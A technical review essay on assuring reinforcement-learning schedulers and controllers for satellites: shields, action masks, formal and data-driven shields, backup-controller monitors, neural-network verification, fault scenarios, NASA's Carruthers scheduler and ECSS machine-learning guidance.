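A shield checks each action after the policy has chosen it and replaces any action that breaks a rule. During training, a policy with a mask learns from the action the satellite took, whereas a policy with a shield may or may not receive information about the replacement. The program can also subtract a penalty from the reward for each replacement.

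If the code and the readings are correct, either method guarantees that the satellite never carries out an action the rule forbids, but the permitted actions may still be unsafe. ConstellAI's mask, for instance, blocked images with no target in view but allowed the scheduler to drain a battery. Designers must also decide what happens if the rules forbid every action. AVS Lab's code cancels a mask that does this, and the policy may then choose any action.

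The shield in Nagano and Schaub's wheel-fault tests has two rules. If the battery is below 25 per cent of capacity, the satellite must charge. If any reaction wheel exceeds 70 per cent of its maximum speed, the satellite must desaturate its wheels (also called momentum management).

AVS Lab's version uses the same thresholds but raises the battery limit as the Earth's shadow approaches. By default, it assumes that the battery charges or drains at 100 per cent per orbit. If the shadow lasts a third of an orbit, the limit stays at 25 per cent until a third of an orbit before the shadow begins, then rises to 48 per cent with a tenth of an orbit to go and 58 per cent at the edge of the shadow. Inside the shadow, where charging wouldn't work, this version never forces it, but it also doesn't stop the policy from using the remaining energy to take pictures. AVS Lab warns that such shields have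 edge cases that are hard to predict, and recommends formally computed ones where stronger guarantees are necessary.

### How a broken part defeats the two rules

Suppose a wheel loses power while spinning at 75 per cent of its maximum speed. The 70 per cent rule forces momentum management, but a wheel without power can't transfer its momentum to the satellite for the thrusters to remove. A minute later the wheel is still above the limit, so the shield forces the same action again. This continues until friction slows the wheel or the battery rule takes over. With a dead wheel, the satellite may also be unable to turn its panels towards the Sun.

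While a wheel is above the limit, the shield overrides the policy's choices. The policies trained with dead wheels had learned to avoid momentum management, but the shield then forces it anyway. Nagano and Schaub started every wheel at 60 per cent or less, so no dead wheel began above the limit, and they don't report how often the shield forced a useless action. The shield was active in their dead-wheel tests, and in the worst cases most runs still ended early.

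Other faults weaken the rules in different ways:

| Fault | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Wheel without power above 70% | Forces an action that can't slow the wheel |
| Speed reading stuck at 60% | Never forces momentum management for that wheel |
| Speed reading stuck at 75% | Forces momentum management whenever the battery rule doesn't apply |
| Battery with 40% of its capacity left | Forces charging at 16 watt-hours instead of 40 |

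In the last case, those 16 watt-hours are barely enough for one pass through the shadow.

### Shields computed from a safety model

A formal shield replaces the engineer's thresholds with a calculation. *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) starts from the requirement that the battery never falls below 20 per cent and wheel speed never exceeds 80 per cent. The requirement is written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen.

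They then build a safety model, a small Markov decision process with only the quantities that matter for the requirement: charge, wheel speed and how fast the satellite is rotating. They divide these into 100 states. For every state and each of four modes, they run 10,000 short simulations with random orientations and count where the satellite is three minutes later. This takes about four million simulations and gives a table of probabilities, from which they compute three shields:

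- The one-step shield permits an action if the chance of breaking the requirement at the next step is below 5 per cent.
- The two-step shield also treats a state as unsafe if no permitted action remains there.
- The Q-optimal shield calculates the chance of a violation over a longer period, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards, and permits an action if that chance is below 5 per cent.

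Suppose taking a picture has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a limit immediately and a further 10 per cent chance of leading to a state where every action is too risky. The one-step shield permits the picture, but the two-step shield forbids it.

In the main test, the satellite had to take five images within three orbits, alternating between two modes. The researchers ran each combination of policy and shield 1,000 times. These are the results for the two-step shield:

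| What the policy trained on | Shield in use | Task completed | Limit broken | Satellite lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Task only | Two-step | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Task and limits | None | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |
| Task and limits | Two-step | 86.2% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Task and limits, with the shield on | Two-step | 72.6% | 1.2% | 0% |

The best combination was a policy that learned the limits without a shield and was given one after training. In its successful runs, the shield replaced about 4 of 90 actions. When the policy trained with the shield on, the shield replaced 47, because the policy had learned to rely on it. Such a policy would be a poor choice for a satellite with a fault that makes the shield unreliable.

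A shield makes a satellite miss some images but helps it survive to take more later. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested four shields over 90 orbits and found that policies with a shield collected reward more slowly but collected more in total.

The results of Reed and colleagues are much better than the formal guarantee. A 95 per cent chance of staying safe at each step guarantees only

0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

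over 90 steps, whereas the shielded satellites broke a limit in about 1 per cent of runs. A stricter guarantee was not available. Older methods permit an action only if no possible sequence of events leads to a violation, and in this model they never found a permitted action.

Reed and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the safety model. That model was built only from simulations with working wheels. If a wheel fails, the table may still list a 98 per cent chance that momentum management will slow the wheels, when the true chance is close to zero. The formal shield shares this weakness with the hand-written one, because its proof is correct for a healthy satellite and no longer applies to the one in orbit.

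### Shields learned from data

A model with 100 states also leaves out detail, so its probabilities may be wrong even for a healthy satellite. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, estimated that error and included it in the shield. They collected 125,000 simulated one-minute steps for each mode and fitted a model that predicts the next state, with a bound on the prediction error. They divided the possible conditions into 51,450 states and gave each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The shield uses the worst-case values in each range. Building the model took 17 hours, and computing the shield took less than five minutes.

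For 59.6 per cent of the states, the method could guarantee safety for the next two steps. For 20.4 per cent, it found no action with such a guarantee. In a simulation of 1,000 satellites over ten orbits, all stayed safe with the shield, whereas without it every satellite failed well before the end, usually because it ran out of power.

The unshielded satellites chose their actions at random, though, and only one of the 35 actions pointed the panels at the Sun. The test shows that the shield can protect a satellite from a very bad policy, but not how it works with a trained one, as Reed and Lahijanian acknowledge. By the rule of 3/n, 1,000 runs without a failure support a failure probability of at most 0.3 per cent per ten orbits. If the probability were 0.3 per cent, about 19 per cent of satellites would survive a year.

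When the requirement was to stay safe for all time, the method found no permitted action. Reed and Lahijanian think this is probably because their model leaves out useful information, such as the direction of the wheels' momentum. Small uncertainties also add up. If the model's upper bound on the chance of a violation is 0.1 per cent for each one-minute step, the bound for the whole period passes 5 per cent after about 51 minutes and approaches 100 per cent over unlimited time.

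Newer work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees during and after learning, but requires a system with a finite number of states and known safety-related behaviour. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities from samples and compute a shield that is safe, with high confidence, for the worst probabilities that fit the data. More samples make the shield less restrictive. If an action causes no violation in 300 trials, its true risk could still be 1 per cent, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 per cent must forbid it. After 30,000 trials without a violation, the shield can permit it. But samples collected before a wheel fails describe only the working wheel, so adding more of them does not show how risky the action is after the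 failure.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state, and demonstrates it in small grid worlds. In one, an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but slipped into lava throughout training. In another, the shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst move, and the agent learned to avoid the opponent consistently. A satellite designer could treat component faults as the opponent's moves. But if the opponent can break any part at any time, there may be no safe action left, as happened to Reed and colleagues with the strictest methods.

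### Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor can take control away from the policy, rather than correcting individual actions as a shield does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs until the monitor detects that continuing would violate the safety conditions. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. This backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. A satellite's backup could point the panels at the Sun and stop taking images, and a router's backup could follow stored shortest paths.

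The switch has to happen while the backup can still recover. *Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how to choose that moment for a system that must keep an angle within limits. The monitor predicts the angle at the next decision, a time τ away, as

angle + τ·(rate of change) + ½·τ²·(acceleration)

Suppose a satellite's pointing error is 6 degrees and is growing by 2 degrees per second, with an acceleration of 0.5 degrees per second squared. If the threshold is 8 degrees, the backup takes over now, because the error will be 8.25 degrees in one second. The threshold must be below the angle at which the backup would need more torque than the motors can produce. If the backup applies 0.02 newton-metres per degree and the motors can produce at most 0.2 newton-metres, that angle is 10 degrees.

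If a fault halves the available torque, the backup reaches its limit at 5 degrees. With the threshold still at 8 degrees, the monitor leaves the policy in control until the backup can no longer respond as its proof assumes. The fault has made the switching rule wrong, even though the backup hasn't changed. A backup that uses the same broken wheel as the policy may not work at all.

A monitor also has to predict far enough ahead. A base load of 20 watts uses only 2 watt-hours in a six-minute scheduling interval but about 12 in a full pass through Earth's shadow. A monitor that predicts only one interval ahead may therefore approve taking a picture that leaves the satellite too little energy for the rest of its time in shadow.

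### What neural-network verification can prove

Neural-network verification examines the policy itself. It can prove that a network gives a certain answer for every input in a range, which includes infinitely many cases that testing could only sample. Imagine a tiny network that charges whenever

4·max(0, 0.5 − b) − w

is positive, where b is the battery charge and w is the wheel speed, both as fractions. An engineer wants to know whether it always charges when b is between 0.20 and 0.25 and w is between 0 and 0.7. The first term then lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Subtracting w leaves at least 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the answer is yes.

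In a larger network, these ranges become too wide to be useful because the calculation ignores how the neurons depend on one another. An exact method separates the case where each "max" is zero from the case where it is positive. A network with two layers of 512 neurons, the size that Nagano and Schaub used, would have up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations of these cases if every neuron had this form. Verification programs can rule out most of them in groups, but some questions still take too long to answer.

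Such a proof covers the command but not its effect. If a failed wheel prevents the satellite from turning, the network still commands charging, as proved, but the battery drains. A proof that the battery never runs out has to cover the closed loop, which is the network together with a model of the satellite. The verifier starts with a range of conditions, finds every action the network could output, calculates the range of possible results, and repeats this for each step.

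These ranges tend to grow. If each step widened them by 5 per cent, they would be nine times as wide after the 45 intervals of a three-orbit schedule and about 120,000 times as wide after a day. Once a range includes conditions that lead to different actions, the verifier also has to follow each action separately.

*Artificial intelligence techniques for GNC design, implementation, and verification* (2022), the AI4GNC Consortium's study for the European Space Agency, reports closed-loop results for a neural network that lands a rocket, but only for vertical motion. With one method, the consortium proved that a rocket starting 80 to 100 metres up, and falling at 10 to 20 metres per second, would be falling at between 8 and 8.3 metres per second when it reached 22 metres. Another method needed a simpler network, so its results apply to a smaller one trained to imitate the original. For the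 full three-dimensional landing, the consortium relied on 1,000 simulated runs, of which 30 failed to meet the requirements, mainly because the network had trained without wind.

Because a satellite's orbit repeats, a proof about one orbit can extend to many. If engineers prove that any satellite starting an orbit with at least 60 per cent charge also ends it with at least 60 per cent, the result covers any number of orbits. The proof holds only while the battery, panels and wheels match the model.

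Proofs about a whole fleet are harder than proofs about one satellite. If each satellite has 100 possible states, as in the model of Reed and colleagues, ten satellites have 10²⁰ combinations, before counting failures. When a requirement concerns a single satellite, such as its battery charge, engineers can avoid checking these combinations by proving that the requirement holds whatever requests the other satellites send. They can't do this for a requirement such as "some satellite photographs every wildfire within two hours", because it depends on what all the satellites do together.

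### Changing the limits after a fault

If the satellite detects a fault correctly, it can switch to limits that suit its new condition. After a wheel fails, the 70 per cent rule should no longer trigger momentum management because of that wheel, but it should still apply to the others. If a battery has only 40 per cent of its capacity left, the 25 per cent threshold must rise to 62.5 per cent to keep the original reserve of 40 watt-hours.

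When a component fails, a formal shield needs a new model, which takes time to build. Engineers could prepare shields before launch, but a satellite with 20 components that might fail would need one shield for its healthy state, 20 for single faults and 190 for pairs of faults. At 17 hours each, these would take about 150 days to build on one computer. It is more practical to prepare shields for the most likely single faults and use a simple backup for everything else.

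For undetected faults, designers could use limits that are safe for both a healthy and a damaged satellite. Healthy satellites would then capture fewer images, and there may be no action that satisfies both models, as when the healthy model permits only momentum management and the damaged model permits only charging.

The shield could also check whether the actions it forces work. If three rounds of momentum management don't lower the wheel's speed reading, for example, the shield could stop forcing them and hand control to the backup. This check would catch both a dead wheel and a reading stuck at 75 per cent, without needing to identify the fault. It would miss a reading stuck at 60 per cent, because that never triggers the rule.

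### When many satellites fall back at once

Safe mode is the last of these limits. Nagano and Schaub note that a single satellite loses data when it enters safe mode. For a fleet, the loss also depends on how many satellites enter it at the same time.

Suppose each of 500 satellites spends one day a year in safe mode. If these days are spread evenly, one or two satellites are out of service at any time, and the others can cover for them. If they all fall on the same day, the fleet loses the same 500 satellite-days, but its customers have no service that day.

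Identical limits make this more likely. A solar storm, for example, could push the wheels of many satellites past 70 per cent within hours. In a communications fleet, the problem could also spread because satellites that take over the traffic use more power and may drain their batteries to the limit.

Recovery is also slow. If each satellite needs half an hour of contact with an operator and ten ground stations are available, restoring 500 satellites takes at least 25 hours. Commands that normally travel through other satellites may not arrive, because those satellites have stopped too.

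Operators can reduce the risk by responding differently to doubts about the policy than to danger to the satellite. If engineers discover an error in the shared policy while the batteries and wheels are healthy, the fleet can keep working with a conventional scheduler or stored routes. Only satellites in physical danger need safe mode. Operators can also try new limits on a few satellites before applying them to the rest. To find out whether the fleet would cope if many satellites fell back together, operators would have to simulate that event with a realistic number of ground stations and the traffic the remaining satellites would have to carry.

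## A learned scheduler in flight operations

NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory has used a learned scheduler by default since its launch on 24 September 2025. Carruthers is a single spacecraft, not a fleet, and its scheduler runs on the ground. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling on NASA’s Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* (Zhang, Craig and Waldrop, 2026) is the developers' own account of how they built and tested the scheduler. They know of no earlier large NASA mission whose default scheduler used deep reinforcement learning. Waldrop is also the mission's principal investigator, according to BAE Systems, which built the spacecraft.

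### What the scheduler has to plan

Carruthers studies the exosphere, the cloud of hydrogen that forms the outermost part of Earth's atmosphere. It operates about a million miles from Earth toward the Sun, according to NASA's *Carruthers Geocorona Observatory* pages. Its two ultraviolet cameras point the same way, and each has a wheel with six filter positions. To calculate the amount of hydrogen from an image's brightness, scientists need to know how strongly each camera responds to each wavelength. This response can change in space, so they measure it by photographing stars whose light has already been measured. During the two-month commissioning phase, 321 suitable stars were visible, more than the spacecraft had time to observe. The scheduler chooses among them and fits the observations around the required images of Earth.

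A star shines at many wavelengths at once, so a photograph gives only a total. If S is the list of measured signals, L the table of known starlight and r the unknown response at each wavelength, then

S = L·r + noise

Many different curves r fit the same measurements. The calibration program chooses one that fits well and has a shape close to the curve measured before launch. To score a schedule, Zhang and colleagues simulate this calibration 100 times for each of several ways in which the cameras might degrade. For every camera, filter and important wavelength, they add

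average relative error + ¼ × standard deviation of the error

The total is the schedule's cost. A low cost means a good calibration and has nothing to do with the spacecraft's safety, which depends on a separate set of power rules. When the spacecraft turns towards a star, its solar panels may turn away from the Sun. In Power Regime 1 the battery gains charge, and in Regimes 2 and 3 it loses charge. These are the main rules:

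- Imaging in Regimes 2 and 3 may continue for at most eight hours without a period in Regime 1.
- Regime 2 may take up at most eight hours a day, and Regime 3 at most 12 hours in four weeks.
- Every 24-hour period must contain an unbroken eight hours in Regime 1.
- Only Regime 1 is allowed within eight hours of a blackout, a period reserved for communications, manoeuvres or removing momentum from the reaction wheels.

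### From activity blocks to an approved schedule

The researchers group images into ready-made sequences called activity blocks to reduce the number of possible schedules. If the scheduler chose the target, filters and exposure time of each image separately, it would have about 737,000 options every time, and around 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible schedules for roughly 4,300 images in two months. A block for a star contains the exposures it needs through each filter and allows 30 seconds for each turn of a filter wheel. Scientists define some blocks by hand, and a program generates the others. Operators can check each block against the instrument's rules before the scheduler uses it.

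With blocks, the scheduler makes about 900 decisions with 342 options each, which leaves 10²²⁸⁰ possible schedules. At each decision, an action mask removes about 90 per cent of the options by excluding any block that would break a power rule, overlap a blackout or repeat a one-time calibration. Given the same amount of training, ordinary PPO without these aids never found a schedule that met all the requirements.

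Training covers ten million simulated steps and takes about five hours on one workstation. Each schedule takes 1,700 to 2,000 steps, so the program trains on more than 5,000 complete schedules, whereas ConstellAI's scheduler trained for at most 20 episodes. An early version of the reward consisted only of penalties, and the policy learned to postpone them by repeatedly choosing the 30-second "do nothing" action. The researchers then added a reward for improving the calibration and a small penalty for waiting.

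The trained policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so each run gives a different schedule. The program generates 50 candidates in about half an hour, discards any that miss a requirement and keeps the one with the lowest objective value. The mission operations team and the science operations team then check that schedule independently before it goes to the spacecraft.

The policy therefore never commands the spacecraft directly. A badly trained policy could waste a working day, but it could endanger the spacecraft only if its schedule also passed both teams' checks. This policy is much easier to approve than one that acts on board, but its assurance depends mostly on the rules and the checks.

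### What the feasibility figures cover

Once Zhang and colleagues had finalised the training settings, 99 per cent of the generated schedules were feasible, meaning they met every requirement without manual repair. The remaining 1 per cent all lacked some required science images, such as the daily sequence of the Earth. The researchers don't state how many schedules they generated.

They also write that infeasible schedules are exceedingly rare among the 50 candidates. If each candidate had an independent 1 per cent chance of being infeasible, about 40 per cent of batches would contain at least one, so the infeasible schedules may have come mainly from a few training runs or scenarios. The argument for generating 50 candidates relies on independence, which would make the chance of all 50 failing 0.01⁵⁰, or effectively zero. A realistic failure would affect all 50 at once, for example if a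 new blackout left too little time for the required images.

Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim about power and other operational limits, writing that the mask rules out any violation and so provides "absolute guarantees on spacecraft health". But a mask can only enforce its rules, which the researchers derived from models made before launch.

An invented example shows how the rules could stop working. Suppose the spacecraft uses 100 watts, and its panels produce 130 watts in Regime 1 and 80 in Regime 2. A schedule with 16 hours in Regime 1 and eight in Regime 2 each day gains

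16 × 30 − 8 × 20 = 320 watt-hours

so the battery stays full. If the panels lose 15 per cent of their output, they produce 110.5 and 68 watts, and the daily balance becomes

16 × 10.5 − 8 × 32 = −88 watt-hours

The schedule still obeys every rule, but the battery drains a little more each day. The network can't detect this because none of its 359 inputs is a battery reading. The inputs include the hours spent in each regime, which stay the same when the panels weaken. How much degradation the real rules can tolerate depends on their safety margins, which Zhang and colleagues do not publish.

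The "do nothing" action is always available, so the scheduler always has an allowed action. But the spacecraft stays pointed at its last target while it waits, and the waiting time counts under the power rules. If that target is in Regime 2, a long enough wait would break a limit even though the mask had excluded every forbidden block. The simulator may prevent this, but the paper does not explain how. The teams' final checks should catch such a schedule if they also count waiting time.

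Those checks would catch an error in the power model only if they used a different model. On Earth Observing One, a safety check generated from the planner's model could contain the same mistakes as the model. Zhang and colleagues report that the two Carruthers teams work independently, but they don't say whether the mission operations team does its own calculation of the battery charge or applies the same six power rules.

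### Did learning produce better schedules?

The researchers compared the learned scheduler with three simple rules for choosing stars. One picks a permitted star at random. The other two estimate how uncertain the camera's response would still be after each possible observation. The A-optimality rule minimises the sum of the variances at all wavelengths. The D-optimality rule minimises a determinant, which for unrelated errors is the product of the variances. Suppose one star would leave variances of 1 and 9 at two wavelengths, and another would leave 4 and 4. A-optimality selects the second star, because its sum is 8 rather than 10, while D-optimality selects the first, because its product is 9 rather than 16.

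| Method | Cost, one month | Cost, two months | Time spent on stars, two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 289.56 | 270.48 | 36.9% |
| A-optimality | 268.03 | 260.41 | 35.7% |
| D-optimality | 283.31 | 252.64 | 37.2% |
| Learned scheduler | 256.98 | 189.94 | 30.7% |

The learned schedule's cost was 4 per cent lower than the best rule's over one month and 25 per cent lower over two months. It also spent less time on stars, which left more time for the Earth.

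But these rules are weak competitors because each picks one star at a time without planning ahead. The researchers also had to adjust the schedules by hand because the required observations did not all fit. They argue that the problem is far too large for conventional solvers, but they don't report trying one with the same activity blocks. Simulated annealing could have used the same blocks, rules and objective, and in ConstellAI it did better than the learned scheduler on large problems.

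The scoring also favored the learned policy, because its training reward used the same set of possible camera degradations as the final cost. The simple rules did not train on that set, so the gap between them may be smaller if the real cameras degrade differently. The researchers report only the best schedule for each method and period, so the table doesn't show how much the result would vary if they trained the policy again.

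### Retraining after a change

The Colorado researchers tried to train a single policy that could cope with many conditions. The Carruthers team instead changes the rules and trains a new policy when conditions change, so nobody has to prove that the policy would work in other conditions. A retrained policy would normally need a full set of new tests, but this matters less for Carruthers because the two teams check every finished schedule.

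The team tried this strategy in a readiness test before launch. A large blackout for a spacecraft manoeuvre moved by three days, which made the existing multi-week plan unusable. The science team had 12 hours to deliver a new one. They changed only the blackout times in the mask, and the program produced a conflict-free schedule in about six hours without manual adjustments. Zhang and Waldrop report a similar stress test in an earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Spacecraft Science Operations Scheduling*. After a simulated anomaly changed a constraint, the program took under six hours to retrain and plan three months of science operations, 1,216 in total.

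Retraining also helped during ordinary preparations, when power budgets, permitted exposure times and pointing windows all changed within weeks of the spacecraft's delivery. Zhang and colleagues write that such updates had previously taken days of error-prone work, but could be made within hours using the new system. If no major constraint changes, operators can skip the training and use the existing policy to produce new schedules, which Zhang and Waldrop estimate would take 25 minutes.

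In all these cases, the engineers knew what had changed and could write it as a rule. They also had twelve hours, enough for two complete attempts of five and a half hours each and an hour for both teams to check the result. A damaged satellite may not have that long. The satellite in Nagano and Schaub's wheel-fault tests would complete almost four orbits during one round of retraining. If its battery were badly worn, it could run out of power in the first shadow. An on-board shield or safe mode would have to protect it until the new schedule arrived.

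Waiting for contact can delay a new schedule much more than training does. Before launch, Zhang and Waldrop expected six-hour communication windows about twice a week through NASA's Deep Space Network. If these windows start every three and a half days and a part fails just after one ends, the operators learn of the failure more than three days later. Training and candidate generation then take nearly all of the six-hour window, and the teams still have to check the schedule. Unless the operators can arrange an extra contact, they have to wait at least another three days to send the new schedule. The spacecraft would follow the old schedule or stay in safe mode for almost a week.

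Retraining doesn't help with an undiagnosed fault. If nobody notices that the solar panels have lost 15 per cent of their output, the new policy trains with the old power rules and makes the same mistake. A robust policy has an advantage, at least in principle, since Nagano and Schaub's fault-trained policies improved survival even without information about the fault.

Retraining is also harder for a fleet. If 500 satellites with different amounts of wear each needed their own policy, one workstation would take about 115 days to train all 500 policies. An operator could use more computers or train one policy for each group of similar satellites, but somebody would still have to diagnose every satellite and check every schedule.

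### The flight record and NASA's approval

When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, the scheduler had been in use for six continuous months. That period included about four months with images and less than one month of the primary science mission. NASA (2026) reports that Carruthers took its first images on 17 November, 54 days after launch, made its final manoeuvre into its target orbit on 8 January, and began its 24-month primary science mission on 1 March.

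The paper doesn't state how many schedules the team sent to the spacecraft, how often they retrained the policy or whether either team ever rejected a schedule. If the team had sent one schedule a month for six months and all had worked, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of a bad schedule would still be 39 per cent. With 26 weekly schedules, it would be 11 per cent. By comparison, the conventional planner on the Perseverance rover has a published record of more than 10,000 planning cycles, with counts of the problems found before and after launch.

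Zhang and colleagues report that the scheduler entered flight operations after NASA approved it, but they don't describe who reviewed it, which tests it had to pass or what conditions NASA attached. NASA's summaries of the mission's progress up to the start of primary science don't mention the scheduler. The approval shows that NASA accepted this way of working for this mission, but other operators can't use it as a model without knowing what evidence NASA required.

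No published test has also examined how the scheduler copes with a failed component. The readiness test moved a blackout, which resembles a lost access window more than a broken part. A fuller test campaign could disable a filter wheel, reduce the solar panels' output or cancel a communication window, and measure how long the teams took to find the problem and replace the schedule. A stuck filter wheel would suit the retraining strategy because the engineers could remove every block that needs another filter. Weaker panels would be a harder test because the engineers would first have to discover that the power rules were wrong.

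### Learned controllers on board

Some of the missing evidence can come only from running a controller on live readings in orbit. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes a learned scheduler on LIME, a small satellite owned and operated by a third party. The policy took the battery charge, wheel speeds, position and orientation as input and chose whether to charge, desaturate the wheels or drift (cancel any queued tasks).

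The learned scheduler had no authority over the satellite. It ran in a container, a software environment separate from the flight software, and only recorded what it would have done. The researchers planned to give it more responsibility in two stages, both left to future work. People would first approve each action, and later the scheduler would act alone within types of action that the operator had approved. The researchers don't report how long the scheduler ran in orbit.

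The policy was not ready for a larger role. In ground checks, the researchers varied the battery charge and wheel speed and looked at which action the policy chose. At first the choices seemed random, even when the battery was almost empty. After they retrained it with a smaller battery and lower wheel-speed limits, it drifted almost regardless of its inputs. The simulated satellite also used thrusters to remove momentum, whereas LIME uses magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

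The flight was more informative about the connections between the policy and the satellite. After launch, the researchers found that some readings, including the wheel speeds, were in the wrong columns, and that some units differed between the satellite and the simulator. Such errors can be hard to detect. The policy receives both battery charge and wheel speed as fractions, so if a wheel speed of 0.8 ended up in the battery's column, the policy's input would show the battery as 80 per cent full. The value would also pass a check that it lay between 0 and 1. The researchers now match readings by name instead of by column number.

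To stay within the satellite's data limit, they at first sent down only the policy's choices, without the readings behind them, so they could not reliably tell why the policy had made each choice. They restored the most important readings once the limit was raised.

In *Stability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Inspection*, Lei, Lippay and colleagues (2025) tested learned tasking in simulation and in a ground test with some real hardware. One policy divided 20 inspection points around an object among three satellites, and another steered each satellite to its next point. In simple simulations, the satellites visited every point in all 50 trials and took 1,106 seconds on average. In the hardware test, a quadrotor drone stood in for one satellite and a computer simulated the other two. They again visited all 20 points, but took 1,485 seconds. A run-time assurance program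 corrected commands that would have broken limits on speed or distance, which slowed the satellites down, but they still exceeded the speed limit several times.

The hardware result comes from a single trial of about 25 minutes. By the formula for clean trials, one success is compatible with a failure probability as high as 95 per cent. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that statistically significant conclusions would need more formal testing. All three satellites kept working throughout, so the trial doesn't show whether two could have finished the third one's share.

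In other flight tests, learned controllers have actually controlled motion, but not tasks. On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned policy to steer Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues believe this was the first time a learned policy had controlled a free-flying robot in space (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). *LeLaR* (2025) claims in its full title to be the first in-orbit demonstration of an AI-based controller for a satellite's orientation.

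In July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit and without human intervention. The flight also tested two kinds of safeguard (AFRL, 2026). A watchdog detects when the network approaches an unverified situation, so that a backup can take over, and guardrails intervene when the satellite nears a safety limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded while the network stayed in control. The flight therefore did not test whether a backup could take over in time. AFRL's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the network and mentions no test with a failed component.

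## What standards bodies, regulators and operators ask for

Laws and licence conditions bind every operator they cover. A technical standard usually binds a company only if a customer writes it into a contract, and guidance is likewise voluntary unless a contract refers to it. Research proposals have even less force. The European space documents on machine learning are mostly guidance or research, and they deal mainly with programs that recognise images or detect anomalies, so engineers have to adapt much of the advice for a learned scheduler or router.

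### Standards and guidance in European space projects

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) is a joint effort of ESA, national space agencies and European industry. Its standards state what a supplier must achieve and leave the method open. According to ECSS (2025), its main software standard applies "to the extent defined by the tailoring process", in which a project selects the requirements it needs. The standard covers both ground and on-board software, so it can apply to a scheduler in a control room. ECSS revised it on 30 April 2025, along with a companion standard on software quality, *Software product assurance* (2025).

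Brauer (2021), in *Handbook*, explained that the ECSS quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and are not adapted to learning systems. A working group was then starting on guidance for learning systems, which ECSS published as its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It advises suppliers to follow the existing software standards as far as they can and to omit only activities that make no sense for a learned model. For example, reviewing source code line by line reveals little about a neural network.

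ECSS may follow the handbook with a binding version. Its chart of standards (ECSS, 2025) lists a new one, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", as in production or planned as of October 2025. ECSS's *Space engineering*, a download page with a notice from June 2026, still lists the November 2024 edition of the handbook. ECSS also planned to restructure all its standards and release them as "Issue D" in early 2026, so a contract that refers to an ECSS document should name the edition.

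### Reinforcement learning in the handbook

The handbook concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in data without such answers. It defines reinforcement learning and covers it briefly in the chapter on data quality, but contains no test, measure or pass mark specifically for it.

ECSS distinguishes model-based learning, in which the program builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan ahead, from model-free learning, in which the program learns a policy directly from the results of its actions. ECSS describes the model-free approach as generally simpler and more robust because errors in a model can't affect it.

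That is true only if the program learns from the real system. Q-learning and PPO are model-free, but the schedulers and routers described so far learned in simulators, and a simulator is also a model. Any scheduler trained in ConstellAI's simulator, for example, learns that imaging uses no power, whether or not it builds a model of its own. Engineers therefore have to check the simulator for model-free methods too.

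### Treating the simulator as data

Much of the handbook concerns data sets, but a policy trained in a simulator does not start with one. The closest equivalent is the set of situations the simulator produces, so engineers can apply the advice on data by treating each simulated failure, link outage or traffic pattern as a sample.

ECSS recommends defining an operational design domain first, meaning the range of conditions in which the system has to work. For a router on 100 satellites, this could include zero to three failed satellites, link outages of between one second and one day, traffic of up to 70 per cent of capacity, and a delay of up to five seconds before a satellite learns of a failure. If the engineers divide each of these four quantities into four levels, they have

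4⁴ = 256

combinations. A test of 3,000 random cases would cover each combination only about 12 times. By the rule of 3/n, showing that the router fails in less than 1 per cent of cases in every combination takes 300 clean trials for each, or 76,800 in total. The overall average might look excellent after 3,000 trials even if the router always failed in one rare combination.

The handbook also recommends separate data for training, choosing settings and the final test. It suggests a split of 80, 10 and 10 per cent for small data sets and 98, 1 and 1 per cent for those with more than a million samples. These proportions matter less for a router, because a simulator can easily produce new cases. The final test should still use failures that did not influence training or the choice of settings.

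Splitting the cases at random between training and testing may not be enough. Suppose 20 satellites follow one another along the same orbit, about five minutes apart. If satellite 7 fails in a training case, a test in which satellite 8 fails five minutes later has almost the same geometry. The test would then mostly measure memorization of the training case. ECSS calls this data leakage and warns that it can be hard to notice. Engineers could avoid it by reserving whole orbital planes, or a whole type of failure, for the final test.

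On simulated data, the handbook focuses mainly on how well they represent reality. Even a detailed simulator differs from reality in ways that are hard to quantify. ECSS advises calibrating the simulator with real measurements where they exist. An operator can do this with its own records of laser-link outages, but outside researchers usually lack them.

### Testing the trained policy

Some of the handbook's tests work for a learned controller with little change. One is to report results separately for important groups of cases. Suppose a router delivers 9,960 of 10,000 test packets, or 99.6 per cent. If all 40 lost packets came from a group of 100 in which a satellite next to the destination had failed, the delivery ratio for that group was 60 per cent. As explained earlier, a Q-table's entries near the destination may be barely trained, so this group's result should be reported separately.

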